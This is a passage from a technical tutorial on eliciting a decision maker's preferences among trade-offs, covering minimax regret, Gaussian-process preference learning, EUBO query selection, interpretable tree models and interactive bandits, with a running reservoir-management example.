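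One way to pick the pair is to assume that the manager will choose the better plan, and minimise the largest loss that could still remain. Toffano and colleagues call this loss setwise regret. In the reservoir example, this means asking about A and D. The worst case is a weight of 0.5, where both are worth 5.5 and B is worth 6.5, a loss of 1. Asking about B and D could leave a loss of 2. Calculating setwise regret for every pair is slow, so Toffano and colleagues propose a shortcut. Each plan on the list is best at some corner. For each pair, the planner calculates how much worse each plan is than the other at the corner where the other is best. It then picks the pair for which the smaller of these two gaps is largest. For A and D both gaps are 8, and the shortcut also picks that pair.

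They ran both rules, and a variant that adds the two gaps together, on 960 random problems with up to 30 suppliers and 60 components. The shortcut needed slightly fewer questions than setwise regret and a little over half the computing time, judged by the average ratio to the best rule on each group of problems. Adding the gaps led to more questions, probably because a large gap can offset a small one in the sum, and the planner learns almost nothing from an answer on the side of the small gap. The average number of questions stayed below 15 in every group, but these averages leave out problems that took more than two hours, which included half the problems in the hardest group.

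So perfecting the choice of pair brings little benefit, at least among rules that already look for an informative one. The shortcut mainly reduces waiting time, and this advantage shrinks on large problems, where finding the plans takes far longer than choosing a pair.

### Estimating the weights instead of cutting

A cut is permanent. If the authority's weight is 0.6 and it chooses D over B by mistake, the planner discards every weight above 0.4, and no later answer can bring the right one back. Toffano and colleagues acknowledge this as a weak point of their method. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*, use a model in which the better option is merely more likely to win:

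$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}.$$

For B against D, the difference in utility is $10w - 4$. The probability that the authority chooses B is 88% if the weight is 0.6, 73% if it is 0.5 and 27% if it is 0.3. If the authority does choose B, a planner that cuts every weight inconsistent with an answer would discard 0.3, but this one keeps it as a less likely candidate. The planner looks for the weights that make all the answers so far most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate), and a mistaken answer loses influence as other answers accumulate.

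Defresne and colleagues also change how the planner finds pairs. Earlier methods of this kind solved two hard optimisation problems for every question. Their method prepares 10,000 random solutions in advance, sorts them into clusters with similar scores, and keeps 25 different estimates of the weights. For each question, the planner picks two clusters at random and takes the solution from each that ranks highest on a mixture of average estimated utility and disagreement among the 25 estimates. Disagreement counts for more in early questions, and utility counts for more in later ones. Some prepared solutions break a constraint; a delivery route might earn too little, for example. They can still be used in questions because people can say which of two solutions they would prefer even if neither is feasible, and only the final recommendation has to be feasible.

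On a problem of configuring a computer from its components, the average loss fell below 10% of the best possible utility after 50 questions. On delivery routes with ten stops and five objectives, it did so after 20. After 100 questions, the loss was 2.2% for computers and 0.5% for routes. An older method, Choice Perceptron, needed 51 questions for computers and 66 for routes to get below 10%, so the new method saved many questions on routes but hardly any on computers. The new method took 0.05 seconds to choose a question even for 100 stops, where the older one reached its five-minute limit. Defresne and colleagues report the quality of the final routes only for 10 and 20 stops. The method needed the clusters on routes, because without them 98% of the pairs were near-duplicates and the final loss was 13.5%.

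Few ministers would answer fifty questions, but a dispatcher might, because the weights can be reused on new problems. The simulated dispatchers answered questions about 50 sets of stops, and the planner then produced routes for ten sets it had not seen before. A dispatcher who instead picks a route from a finished list has to choose again for each new set of stops.

### Effort, mistakes and guarantees

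| Method | What the person has to do | Effect of a wrong answer | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | Rate one swing per objective | Shifts the weights | None |
| Trade-off questions | Find one point of indifference fewer than there are objectives | Shifts the weights | None |
| Analytic hierarchy process | Compare every pair of objectives (10 pairs for 5 objectives) | Other comparisons partly offset it | None, but it reports conflicting answers |
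| Zionts-Wallenius | Accept or refuse a few trades at each corner | Can lead to the wrong corner or to conflicting constraints | The best solution, if utility is linear and the answers are right |
| Minimax regret | About 2 to 33 comparisons, on average, in these tests | Can rule out the true weights for good | A limit on the loss, under the same conditions |
| Maximum likelihood | 20 to 50 comparisons to reach a 10% average loss in these tests | Later answers can outweigh it | None for an individual person |

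The numbers of questions in the last two rows are not directly comparable. A minimax-regret planner stops when it can prove that the loss is small. In the maximum-likelihood tests, the experimenters could calculate the 10% loss because they had invented the decision makers. A real user would not know when they had reached it, and Defresne and colleagues still list a stopping rule as future work. Some research tries to combine the strengths of both approaches. *Élicitation possibiliste de préférences avec un regret Minimax* uses possibility theory, which grades how plausible each candidate is, to keep the guarantees of the regret approach while detecting wrong answers and signs that the assumed utility function doesn't fit.

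The studies of direct questions tested people and found that the weights they gave changed with the wording. The query experiments described here used simulated decision makers with fixed preferences, so they can't show whether a manager would find it easier to compare two supply plans with 60 components than to rate four swings. Toffano and colleagues do cite a 2010 study by Braziunas and Boutilier in which minimax regret worked with real users.

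For a small set of policies, the two kinds of question work well together. Instead of rating the irrigation swing at exactly 60, the authority can say that the rating is between 40 and 80, which puts the weight on power between 0.56 and 0.71. Only A and B can be best in that interval, so the planner can ask the authority to compare those two and choose one. The authority doesn't have to answer any question about D or decide whether irrigation deserves a 45 or a 55.

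## Learning a utility function of unknown shape from noisy answers

Like the maximum-likelihood method, a Bayesian planner can recover from a wrong answer. It assigns a probability to every possible weight and updates them all after each answer. The same approach works when nobody knows whether utility is linear, but it usually needs more answers.

### One answer on the reservoir

Suppose the planner considers three possible weights on power, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and assigns them equal probability. It asks the authority to choose between B and D, and the authority chooses B. The planner models the chance of each answer with the same logistic curve as Defresne and colleagues. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies the old probability of each weight by the chance that an authority with that weight would choose B, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

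| Weight on power | Utility of B minus utility of D | Chance of choosing B | New probability | Best policy at this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | D |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 | B |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.54 | A |

The planner now recommends policy B, which has the highest expected utility at 6.92, just ahead of A at 6.77. B leads only because of the 7% chance that the authority cares mostly about irrigation and answered by mistake. If the planner ruled out the weight 0.2 and kept the relative probabilities of the other two weights the same, A would be slightly ahead.

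If the authority later contradicts itself and chooses D over B, the planner raises the probability that the weight is 0.5 to 62%, because an authority with that weight is the most likely to waver between B and D.

### The best pair to offer is the best pair to ask about

To choose its next question, the planner can score each pair by the expected utility of its better member:

$$\text{EUBO}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{u(\mathbf{V}^{x}),\, u(\mathbf{V}^{y})\}\right].$$

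The letters stand for "expected utility of the best option".

| Pair | Score before any answer | Score after "B over D" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6.77 | 7.35 |
| A, C | 6.72 | 7.09 |
| A, D | 7.10 | 7.08 |
| B, C | 6.70 | 6.96 |
| B, D | 7.17 | 7.05 |
| C, D | 6.22 | 5.63 |

B against D was the best opening question, and the best one now is A against B.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, explain why a question can be judged by how good its options are when answers are free of error. After the authority picks one of the pair, the planner can recommend that policy or a better one, so the question is worth at least as much as the better member. For any other question, the policies the planner would recommend after each possible answer also form a pair, whose better member is worth at least as much as that question. So no question is worth more than offering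 the best pair. The argument applies only when planning one question ahead.

The two policies with the highest expected utility are not always the best pair to offer. At the start, B and C have the highest expected utility, but offering B and D is worth more because D is very good for an authority that B suits badly.

The result also greatly reduces computing time. With 506 products, finding the best question by calculating the value of every possible answer took two weeks, while Viappiani and Boutilier's shortcut took 0.05 seconds. The shortcut starts with a set of options and repeatedly replaces it with the recommendations that would follow each answer, but it can settle on a set that isn't the best.

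When people make mistakes, the rule can choose a question slightly worse than the best one. With the error rate used here, it chooses to ask about A and B, which raises expected utility from 6.92 to 7.10, while asking about A and C or A and D would raise it to 7.15. A and B are often close in value, so the authority is more likely to confuse them. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) prove in *qEUBO* that, for pairs at this error rate, the chosen question is worth at most 0.28 less than the best question answered without error, so expected utility here will be at least 7.07.

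### When no weight fits the answers

So far the planner has assumed linear utility. Under that assumption, a policy's expected utility is its utility at the average weight, and C isn't best at any weight, so the planner will never recommend it. An authority whose utility is power times the square of irrigation chooses B over D and C over B. The planner treats the first answer as evidence that the weight is above 0.4 and the second as evidence that it is below 1/3, so it has to attribute one of them to error.

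Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use no weights and treat the utility of each option as an unknown number. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite list of policies, it gives their utilities a joint normal distribution, with an average for each policy and a correlation for each pair. A planner can apply this method to value vectors in four steps.

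**Prior.** Before any answers, every average is zero, and policies with similar value vectors have similar utilities. A common choice for the correlation is

$$k(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{V}') = \exp\left(-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i (V_i - V'_i)^2\right),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ lets utility change faster from one policy to the next. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the correlation is 0.57 between B and C but only 0.002 between A and D.

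**Likelihood.** The model assumes that a person perceives each utility with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of preferring $x$ to $y$ is then

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(\mathbf{V}^{x}) - u(\mathbf{V}^{y})}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. It behaves much like the logistic one. For a utility difference of 1, it gives 76% with $\sigma = 1$, against 73% for the logistic curve at scale 1.

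**Posterior.** Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a distribution with no simple formula. Chu and Ghahramani therefore find the most probable utilities and fit a normal distribution around them, a technique called the Laplace approximation. Finding the most probable utilities is a convex problem, so a program can't get stuck at a local optimum. After the decision maker chooses B over D, the estimate for B rises and the estimate for D falls by the same amount. A's estimate rises 40% as much as B's, because A is fairly close to B and far from D. C lies between B and D, and its estimate rises only 11% as much as B's.

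The program sets $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ to the values that make the answers so far most probable. It can also fit a separate $\kappa$ for each objective, which can reveal that one objective hardly matters to this person.

The model doesn't require the utility function to be linear, so C can rank first after two or three answers in its favour. It still assumes that the answers reflect some underlying ranking of the policies. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* generalises the model to people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers options too alike for a person to tell apart.

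### Building in that more is better

The drawback of this flexibility is that a Gaussian process does not by default assume that 9 points of power are better than 8 when irrigation stays the same. The planner would have to use questions to learn this obvious preference.

Zintgraf and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced the prior's zero mean with an equally weighted sum of the objectives, and they added comparisons that required no answer from the user. These comparisons automatically rank each policy in a query above an imaginary one with the worst score on every objective, (2, 1) for the reservoir's front, and below one with the best, (10, 9). With simulated users and five objectives, both remedies helped at first. But the weighted sum limited the planner's progress once it had more data, so the researchers switched it off after five queries. The added comparisons didn't have this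 problem, presumably because they are true for any increasing utility function, whereas equal weights are a guess.

Zintgraf and colleagues also restricted queries to policies that the planner can deliver. Asking about policies it cannot deliver could waste time and raise false hopes.

### Testing a new option against a known favourite

The planner also needs a rule for choosing queries under the new model. Many programs use expected improvement, a rule from ordinary optimisation that scores an option by how much it is expected to exceed the current favourite, counting any shortfall as zero.

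Astudillo and colleagues found a trap in this. Suppose the authority has run B for years and the planner knows its utility almost exactly. Putting B in a query then promises no improvement, so the planner asks about A and D instead. It learns which of those two is better, but not whether either beats B. Astudillo and colleagues construct a problem in which the expected loss under this rule never falls below a fixed amount, however many questions the planner asks. With EUBO the loss shrinks to zero, given a finite set of options and some technical conditions. (*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) had already introduced EUBO for pairs.)

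They compared EUBO with several other rules on six simulated problems, giving each rule 150 queries after an initial set of random ones. When each query offered two options, EUBO did best on five of the six problems. Expected improvement did about as well early on but then tended to stall.

### Pairs, rankings and clusters

A query can involve more than two policies. In an early study from 2018, Zintgraf and colleagues compared several query formats in which the planner adds one policy at a time. The table shows what the planner would learn about the four reservoir policies from the authority that likes C best.

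| Format | What the authority does | What it reports | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Compares the previous winner with each new policy | B over A, B over D, C over B | Whether D beats A |
| Ranking | Inserts each new policy into an ordered list | C, B, D, A | Nothing |
| Clustering | Names the best, then sorts the rest into good and poor | C, then B and D, then A | Whether B beats D |

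A fourth format, top-rank, asks for an order among the best three policies and puts the others in one group.

In the first experiment, simulated users had utility functions over five objectives, built from S-shaped or cubic curves. Pairwise queries did worst, especially when the users made larger errors. Full ranking generally did best, though with large errors its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant. Zintgraf and colleagues think a ranking gives better information about the whole utility function, which helps the planner choose what to show next.

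The simulation probably makes ranking look better than it is, though. It counts each added policy as one query, however long the list has become. The simulated ranker also re-judges every policy each time, with new random errors, and the planner keeps the old answers. This amounts to asking the same questions repeatedly, which helps average out mistakes.

In the second experiment, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose among job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation, following a written description of what a fictional person wanted. Each participant spent one minute with each of three formats: pairwise comparison, ranking and clustering (top-rank was left for larger studies). Most preferred ranking as a decision tool and put clustering last, although ranking took slightly more effort and people felt best understood with pairs. All three formats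 reached similar utility. People answered about 15 pairwise queries in the minute, compared with 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries.

Ranking did best in simulation, and people liked it most, but it didn't lead them to better jobs. One minute and three attributes may have been too little for its advantage to appear, or the advantage may come from the simulation's assumptions about errors. A team can choose ranking because people like it, but this evidence gives no reason to expect better decisions from it.

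The last experiment used a real planning problem. Traffic engineers in Amsterdam had simulated two hours of rush-hour traffic in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 settings of the traffic controls. Eleven objectives covered delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. Removing the dominated settings left 75. Two experts from the municipality used the program to choose among these, stopping when they were satisfied.

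One expert started with pairwise queries, answering 22 in about four minutes, and then needed 8 ranking queries in under two. The other started with ranking, answering 12 queries in just over six minutes, and then answered 20 pairwise queries in under three. Both took longer with whichever format came first, so the times are little evidence of which format is faster. Both preferred ranking because it made comparison easier. They also chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise queries. That agreement is encouraging if the two share the city's priorities, but they may not, and nobody knows which setting was best for either.

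Another format has the decision maker pick one favourite from several options. Astudillo and colleagues found that EUBO needed fewer queries to reach a given loss with four options per query than with two. Going from four to six helped less, and less consistently. Their simulations did not account for the extra reading that larger queries require.

### Searching and asking with up to nine objectives

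*Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) combines the Gaussian process with EUBO for problems with too many solutions to list.

1. The planner draws random pairs of designs and asks the decision maker to compare them. It uses $2(d+1)$ pairs when a design has $d$ adjustable variables.
2. It fits the Gaussian process to the answers.
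3. It searches the designs for the pair with the highest EUBO score, asks about that pair, and returns to step 2.
4. After a fixed number of questions, 50 in the experiments, it recommends one design or a short menu.

This is the interactive version. In the a posteriori version, an evolutionary algorithm first approximates the Pareto front, and the planner asks only about designs on that approximate front. Huber and colleagues ran both versions on four problems, each with a different kind of utility function.

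| Problem | Objectives | Simulated utility | Questions, including the opening set | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ7 | 3 | Linear | 62 | A posteriori |
| DTLZ2 | 6 | Based on distance from an ideal point | 70 | Interactive, after a slower start |
| Car cab design | 9 | Piecewise linear | 66 | Interactive, after a slower start |
| WFG3 | 9 | Exponential | 80 | Interactive |

With three objectives, the evolutionary algorithm covers the front well, and the planner benefits from having it from the start. With six or nine, the precomputed front is too sparse. The a posteriori planner quickly finds the best available design near the decision maker's favourite but then cannot improve on it, while the interactive planner keeps refining. This supports the earlier advice to ask questions during the search when there are many objectives. However, the interactive planner has to calculate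 the objectives for many candidate designs between questions, so it suits problems where these calculations are quick.

Modeling utility as a function of the objectives usually worked better than modeling it as a function of the design variables. There are often fewer objectives, and the model then has to learn only what the person wants, not also how designs produce outcomes. Huber and colleagues also added 64 invented comparisons in which one outcome dominates the other, which gave a modest but significant benefit.

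In a test of the effect of mistakes, the simulated decision makers chose wrongly in about 15% or 30% of comparisons between designs in the top 1%. Losses still fell, but more slowly. The test is fair because people are likely to make mistakes when comparing good designs of similar value, and the final choice is among such designs. However, random errors tend to cancel out, while a person who consistently misreads one objective would mislead the planner every time.

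Nine objectives may also be too many for a person to compare. Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) use at most five objectives in their experiments for *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, because they consider comparisons of whole solutions valid only up to that number.

### Ending with a menu

A planner that is still unsure after its last question can offer several policies and let the decision maker choose. Huber and colleagues pick the menu of $k$ policies with the highest expected utility for its best member:

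$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_k} \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i}\ u(\mathbf{V}^{x_i})\right].$$

For $k = 2$, this is the EUBO rule again. In the reservoir example after "B over D", B alone is worth 6.92. Offering A and B is worth 7.35, and adding D brings the menu to 7.48. Adding C as well would gain nothing, because the three possible weights are all linear. (A Gaussian process would usually give C some chance of being the favourite, and so some value on the menu.)

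The gains of 0.43, 0.13 and then zero illustrate a general pattern of diminishing returns. Because of this pattern, a planner that builds a menu by adding the most useful policy at each step is guaranteed at least 63% of the value of the best possible menu. Huber and colleagues compared menus of 1, 4 and 16 items. Larger menus generally lowered the loss, especially when the person had answered few questions or the answers were noisy. The calculation assumes that the person finds the best item on the menu without effort or error, which is more plausible for four items than for sixteen.

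Small menus can also work well when the decision maker has stated some preferences in advance. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, ask for a soft and a hard bound on each objective, sample the part of the front that fits them, and reduce the sample to a few policies that suit a wide range of priorities. On several problems, five policies kept over 99% of the utility available in the full sample. The bounds define that utility, so the figure doesn't show whether the bounds were right.

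### A preference model people can read

The authority can learn from a Gaussian process that C is probably its favourite, but it usually can't get a reason that a council could debate. In *DT-PBO* (2025), Quadt and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which divides policies into groups by simple tests such as whether power is at least 9.

The program builds the tree from comparisons. For each possible test, it counts the comparisons whose winner falls on the high side and loser on the low side, subtracts the number that fall the other way round, and divides the absolute value of the result by the number of comparisons. The test with the highest score becomes the next branch. The program then sets aside the comparisons whose two options this branch separated and repeats the process within each group.

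Suppose the authority that likes C best has compared all six pairs of policies on the reservoir's front. Testing whether power is at least 9 separates A from the rest. A lost all three of its comparisons, so this test scores 3/6, the highest available. Among B, C and D, a test at 3.5 separates D, and a test at 6.5 then separates B from C. The finished tree ranks policies with power between 3.5 and 6.5 first, those between 6.5 and 9 second, those below 3.5 third and those above 9 last.

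The authority could check that list and object to it, but could also misread it as meaning that too much power is bad. More power on this front always comes with less irrigation, and the tree has recorded only one side of that trade-off. A test on whether irrigation was below 3 would have scored just as well as the first test. The same thing happened in Quadt and colleagues' car-design example, where a simulated engineer wanted low weight, gentle deceleration in a crash and little intrusion into the cabin. After 12 questions, the tree's best group had intrusion below 0.07 metres, deceleration below 8.33 and a weight of at least 1,676 kilograms. The engineer didn't want a heavier car for its own sake, but the heavier designs on the front are safer.

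After fitting the tree, the program estimates each group's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate, then chooses questions using the expected utility of the best option (EUBO) with an added term. Without that term, it would never ask the decision maker to compare two policies in the same group, because the tree assigns them the same utility. An evolutionary search then concentrates on the best group.

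Quadt and colleagues compared the method with one based on a Gaussian process and with an older tree method, on problems with two to five objectives and 50 simulated decision makers. Each run allowed only 8 to 20 questions. The table compares results for the final set of solutions with those of a standard evolutionary search that involves no questions.

| Method | Average solution, 4 objectives | Best solution, 4 objectives | Average solution, 5 objectives | Best solution, 5 objectives |
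|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tree method | 41% better | 7% worse | 34% better | 22% worse |
| Gaussian process | 48% better | 76% worse | 53% better | 109% worse |
| Older tree method | 43% better | 131% worse | 43% better | 184% worse |

The new method narrows its search more cautiously, so it more often keeps a solution close to the decision maker's favourite. The search run without questions kept an even better one, but with five objectives it works with 128 solutions, and someone would still have to find the right one among them. The Gaussian-process method in this test also focused differently on the preferred region, so the comparison is better evidence about when to narrow a search than about trees themselves.

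*DT-PBO* compares the two models more directly. Across eight test functions, the tree did slightly worse than a Gaussian process where utility varied smoothly and often better where it was rugged, and it ran 10 to 400 times faster. It struggled with smooth functions of more than seven variables. Trade-offs in most planning problems seem closer to smooth than rugged, so choosing the readable model may mean losing some accuracy. Like a plain Gaussian process, the tree does not assume that more is better. Quadt and colleagues have not yet tested whether real decision makers understand the tree or benefit from reading it.

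### What flexibility costs in questions

For a short list, a simple baseline is to compare the current favourite with each new policy in turn. This finds the best of $n$ policies in $n - 1$ questions without assuming anything about the shape of the utility function, as long as the answers are consistent and correct. It takes three questions for the four reservoir policies, while a planner that assumes linear utility asks only two but could miss C.

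A learned model saves questions only if answers about some policies carry over to others. *DT-PBO* includes a test on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. About 70% of the time, both the tree and the Gaussian process found a person's favourite in fewer than the nine questions the plain method needs. The saving can be much larger on long lists. The plain method would need 74 questions for Amsterdam's 75 traffic settings, whereas the experts were satisfied after about 20, though they may have stopped before finding their favourite.

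On continuous problems, Huber and colleagues used 62 to 80 questions, whereas minimax regret with linear utility averaged 2 to 33 in the tests described earlier. The problems and stopping rules differ, so the gap only roughly indicates how many extra questions it takes to learn a utility function of unknown shape from noisy answers.

How much better a Gaussian process predicts answers than a linear model depends on which options the decision maker compares. In *Preference Learning for Real-World Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Lin, Obeng and Bakshy (2020) had an engineer at Instagram compare the results of past experiments on a recommender system, each with five outcomes. When they picked the pairs at random, both models predicted 90% of the answers correctly. The engineer remarked that many of the options were so bad that nobody would have to choose between them. So Lin and colleagues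 collected another 119 comparisons, this time between nearly optimal options. The linear model predicted 82% of these correctly and the Gaussian process 87%, a difference of about six answers.

That difference is small and comes from one person, but it has a geometric explanation. Any increasing utility function ranks a good option above a terrible one, and its curvature matters only when the options are close. The models trained on random pairs also did little better than chance on nearly optimal pairs, while those trained on nearly optimal pairs did well on random ones. The 12 to 30 random pairs that open Huber and colleagues' procedure may therefore yield little information for the effort of answering them. A team that already has an approximate front could take its opening questions from that front.

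A middle way is to allow curved utility but describe it with few numbers. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) learns a Tchebycheff function from a person's choices, and *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) learns a handful of weight vectors for someone whose priorities vary with context. The Tchebycheff function has no more weights than a linear one, yet it can rank C first. With (10, 9) as the ideal point, it does so for any weight on power between about 0.24 and 0.44. But the chosen formula may be wrong too. When Ungredda and colleagues' program used this same function for people with linear utility, its regret rose.

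## Asking while the agent is still learning

In the methods so far, the planner asks about policies whose scores it can calculate, or at least predict. An agent that learns by trial starts without these scores. If the water authority had no model of its river, it would have to run each policy for several seasons to find out what the policy delivers, and the rainfall would differ every time. Each policy would affect farmers and power stations while the authority tested it. The agent has to learn how the river behaves and what the authority prefers at the same time.

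### Questions about estimates

An inaccurate estimate can lead the authority whose utility is power times the square of irrigation to choose the worse solution. The agent has run C in two dry seasons and estimates its scores at (5, 5.5), but its true scores are (5, 6.5). When the agent asks the authority to choose between C's estimated scores and B's (8, 5), the authority picks B, because B's utility is 200 and C's appears to be 151.25, although it is actually 211.25.

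The answer is still correct about (8, 5) and (5, 5.5), and an agent that stores it that way can keep using it when a better estimate of C arrives. The agent goes wrong if it records "B over C" and stops trying C. The bandit methods described next therefore store the numbers the person saw, not the names of the policies. Even so, the authority has had to answer one question about a choice it will never face.

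Whether the agent should ask or act depends on which uncertainty could still change the decision. If it knows that the weight on power is about 0.6 but has run B only once, it will learn more from another season of B than from another question. If it has years of data on every policy but the weight could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, it should ask. Usually the agent is unsure of both the weight and the policies' results, which makes the choice harder.

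### Interactive Thompson sampling

Researchers mostly study this problem in a simplified setting, the multi-armed bandit. There is only one state. In each round the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward vector. For the reservoir, the arms are the five policies and a round is a season. The usual measure of success is the total regret over $T$ rounds,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u(\boldsymbol{\mu}^{*}) - u(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{a(t)}) \right],$$

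where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{a(t)}$ is the average reward vector of the arm the agent ran in round $t$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}^{*}$ is that of the arm the person would like best. The total levels off once the agent has found the best arm. If it keeps rising in a straight line, the agent is stuck with a worse one.

Thompson sampling is a standard method for problems with a single objective. The agent keeps a probability distribution for the average reward of each arm, draws one value from each distribution, and runs the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little data sometimes gets a high draw, so the agent keeps trying that arm until it has enough data to rule it out.

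*Interactive Thompson Sampling for Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandits* (Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé, 2017) extended this to a person whose weights are unknown. The agent also keeps a distribution over the weights and updates it after each answer by Bayesian logistic regression, which combines the logistic curve with Bayes' rule as in the previous section. Each round has four steps.

1. The agent draws a plausible reward vector for every arm and a plausible set of weights, and finds the best arm under that draw.
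2. It repeats this with fresh draws.
3. If the two draws favour different arms, it shows the person the two winning vectors and asks which is better.
4. It runs the arm from the first draw and records the reward.

Suppose the first draw gives power a weight of 0.55, which makes B the best choice, with scores of (7.7, 5.2). The second gives power a weight of 0.75, which makes A the best choice, with scores of (9.8, 0.9). The agent asks the authority to compare these two vectors and runs B for the season.

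Both kinds of uncertainty can make the draws disagree, so the agent asks fewer questions as it learns, without a preset schedule. But the rule doesn't identify which kind caused a disagreement. The agent may ask the authority even when it is sure of the weights and just hasn't run A often enough.

In experiments, the method needed about as many rounds as ordinary Thompson sampling with a single objective. But it assumes linear utility, so it has the usual trouble with policies like C.

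### GUTS: the same idea for any increasing utility

*Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function* (Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2018) replaces the weights with a Gaussian process, the flexible model of utility described in the previous section. In this method, called Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS), the agent draws two utility functions instead of two sets of weights.

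GUTS has to enforce separately that more is better. Before looking for the best arm, the agent removes every arm whose drawn vector is Pareto-dominated by another in the same draw. It then asks the person a question only if four conditions hold:

- the two draws favour different arms,
- neither of the two winning vectors dominates the other,
- the rewards recorded so far for the two arms differ by more than chance would explain, and
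- enough rounds have passed since the last question.

The third condition is meant to prevent questions based on bad estimates. GUTS applies Hotelling's $T^2$ test, a version of the $t$-test for vectors, with a threshold of 0.01. After two seasons each of B and C, the test would probably find no reliable difference, so GUTS would not ask the authority to compare them. The test assumes normally distributed rewards. It also checks only whether the arms differ, so GUTS can still ask a question when one of the estimates is far from the true value.

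The fourth condition represents a busy person. The agent keeps running arms while the person is unavailable, so its next question may be better informed.

The main test of non-linear preferences used five arms with average rewards of (0, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4), (0.8, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). The simulated user's utility was 6.25 times the product of the two objectives, which makes the middle arm worth 1 and the next best about 0.56. Like C, the middle arm does not rank first under any weighted sum, because the second and fifth arms average (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both objectives.

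On this problem, regret levelled off at every setting with GUTS but never with interactive Thompson sampling. When the user was always available, GUTS's regret came close to that of an agent that knew the utility function from the start. The significance test did not increase regret. So the flexible model works on a problem where the linear one must fail, at least with two objectives, little noise (a variance of 0.005) and a user who answers from a fixed formula.

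### Planning the questions ahead

GUTS is designed to earn good rewards while it learns. Sometimes only the final choice matters, as when the trials take place in a simulator. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) studied that case with separate budgets for trials and questions.

Their method, MCBUL, assumes linear utility and keeps a large collection of candidate weights, whose probabilities it updates after each answer. At each step, the agent can either try an arm or ask a question. To choose, it samples a possible bandit and a possible person from its current beliefs, simulates the remaining trials and questions with them, and checks whether it ends up recommending the right arm. After many simulations, it makes the move that most often led to the right recommendation.

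Ungredda and Branke's rule for when to ask looks only one step ahead. These rehearsals run to the end of both budgets, so they can show when it is better to save a question until the estimates improve. MCBUL found the best arm significantly more often than methods that asked at fixed intervals. However, the number of candidate weights needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

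A person can also direct a learning agent without answering questions. In Q-steering (Vamplew et al., 2017), the decision maker sees a chart of the agent's current estimate of the front and places a target on it. The agent then varies its behaviour over time so that its average reward moves towards the target. With a target of (5, 7), it could run B in some seasons and D in others. The target resembles a reference point, but the front may still shift as the agent learns, and the decision maker may then want to move the target.

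### Estimating new policies from old records

Trials on the real system can be too slow or too risky. *IMO3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how internet companies test changes. A designer proposes a policy, runs it on live traffic for perhaps two weeks, looks at the results and tries again. The paper instead proposes interactive multi-objective off-policy optimisation, which uses records of the old policy to estimate what a new one would have achieved.

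Suppose a news site showed a certain article to 20% of its readers, and a new policy would show it to 60%. Each recorded showing of that article then counts three times. In general, record $j$ gets a multiplier $k_j$, which is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. If the record's reward vector is $\mathbf{r}_j$ and there are $N$ records, the estimate is

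$$\hat{\mathbf{V}} = \frac{\sum_j \min(k_j, M)\, \mathbf{r}_j}{N}.$$

The cap $M$ stops a few records from dominating the estimate when the new policy favours actions the old one rarely took. A low cap makes the estimate steadier but biased.

The program then draws 500 random sets of weights and uses the records to estimate the best policy for each. It calculates how often to show each of these policies so that the answers will determine the designer's weights as precisely as possible. In each round, it shows the designer the estimated value vector of one policy, and the designer says whether it is acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with the current policy. After the last round, the program fits the weights to the answers and returns the best policy for those weights. Choosing later questions based on earlier answers brought no improvement, so the final version doesn't do it.

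Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the regret of the final policy. Leaving out the details of the constants, it is

$$L\,e^{-c_1 T} + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $L$ is the number of policies prepared in advance and $T$ the number of answers. The first part comes from not knowing the designer and shrinks exponentially with more answers. The second comes from not knowing the policies, and no number of answers reduces it. Halving it takes four times as many records.

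Experiments on a standard test problem, car safety, stock investment and news recommendation, all with simulated designers, followed the same pattern. With 20,000 records, the program did worse than a version given the true values, and the gap stayed about the same however many questions the designer answered. When the number of questions was fixed at 100, the gap closed as the number of records grew. If a designer is unhappy with the recommendations, the team should therefore check the estimates before scheduling more interviews.

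The method applies only to decisions that don't affect later rounds. Operating a dam is harder because this month's release changes next month's lake level, and reweighting single records doesn't account for that.

### Changing the weights without retraining

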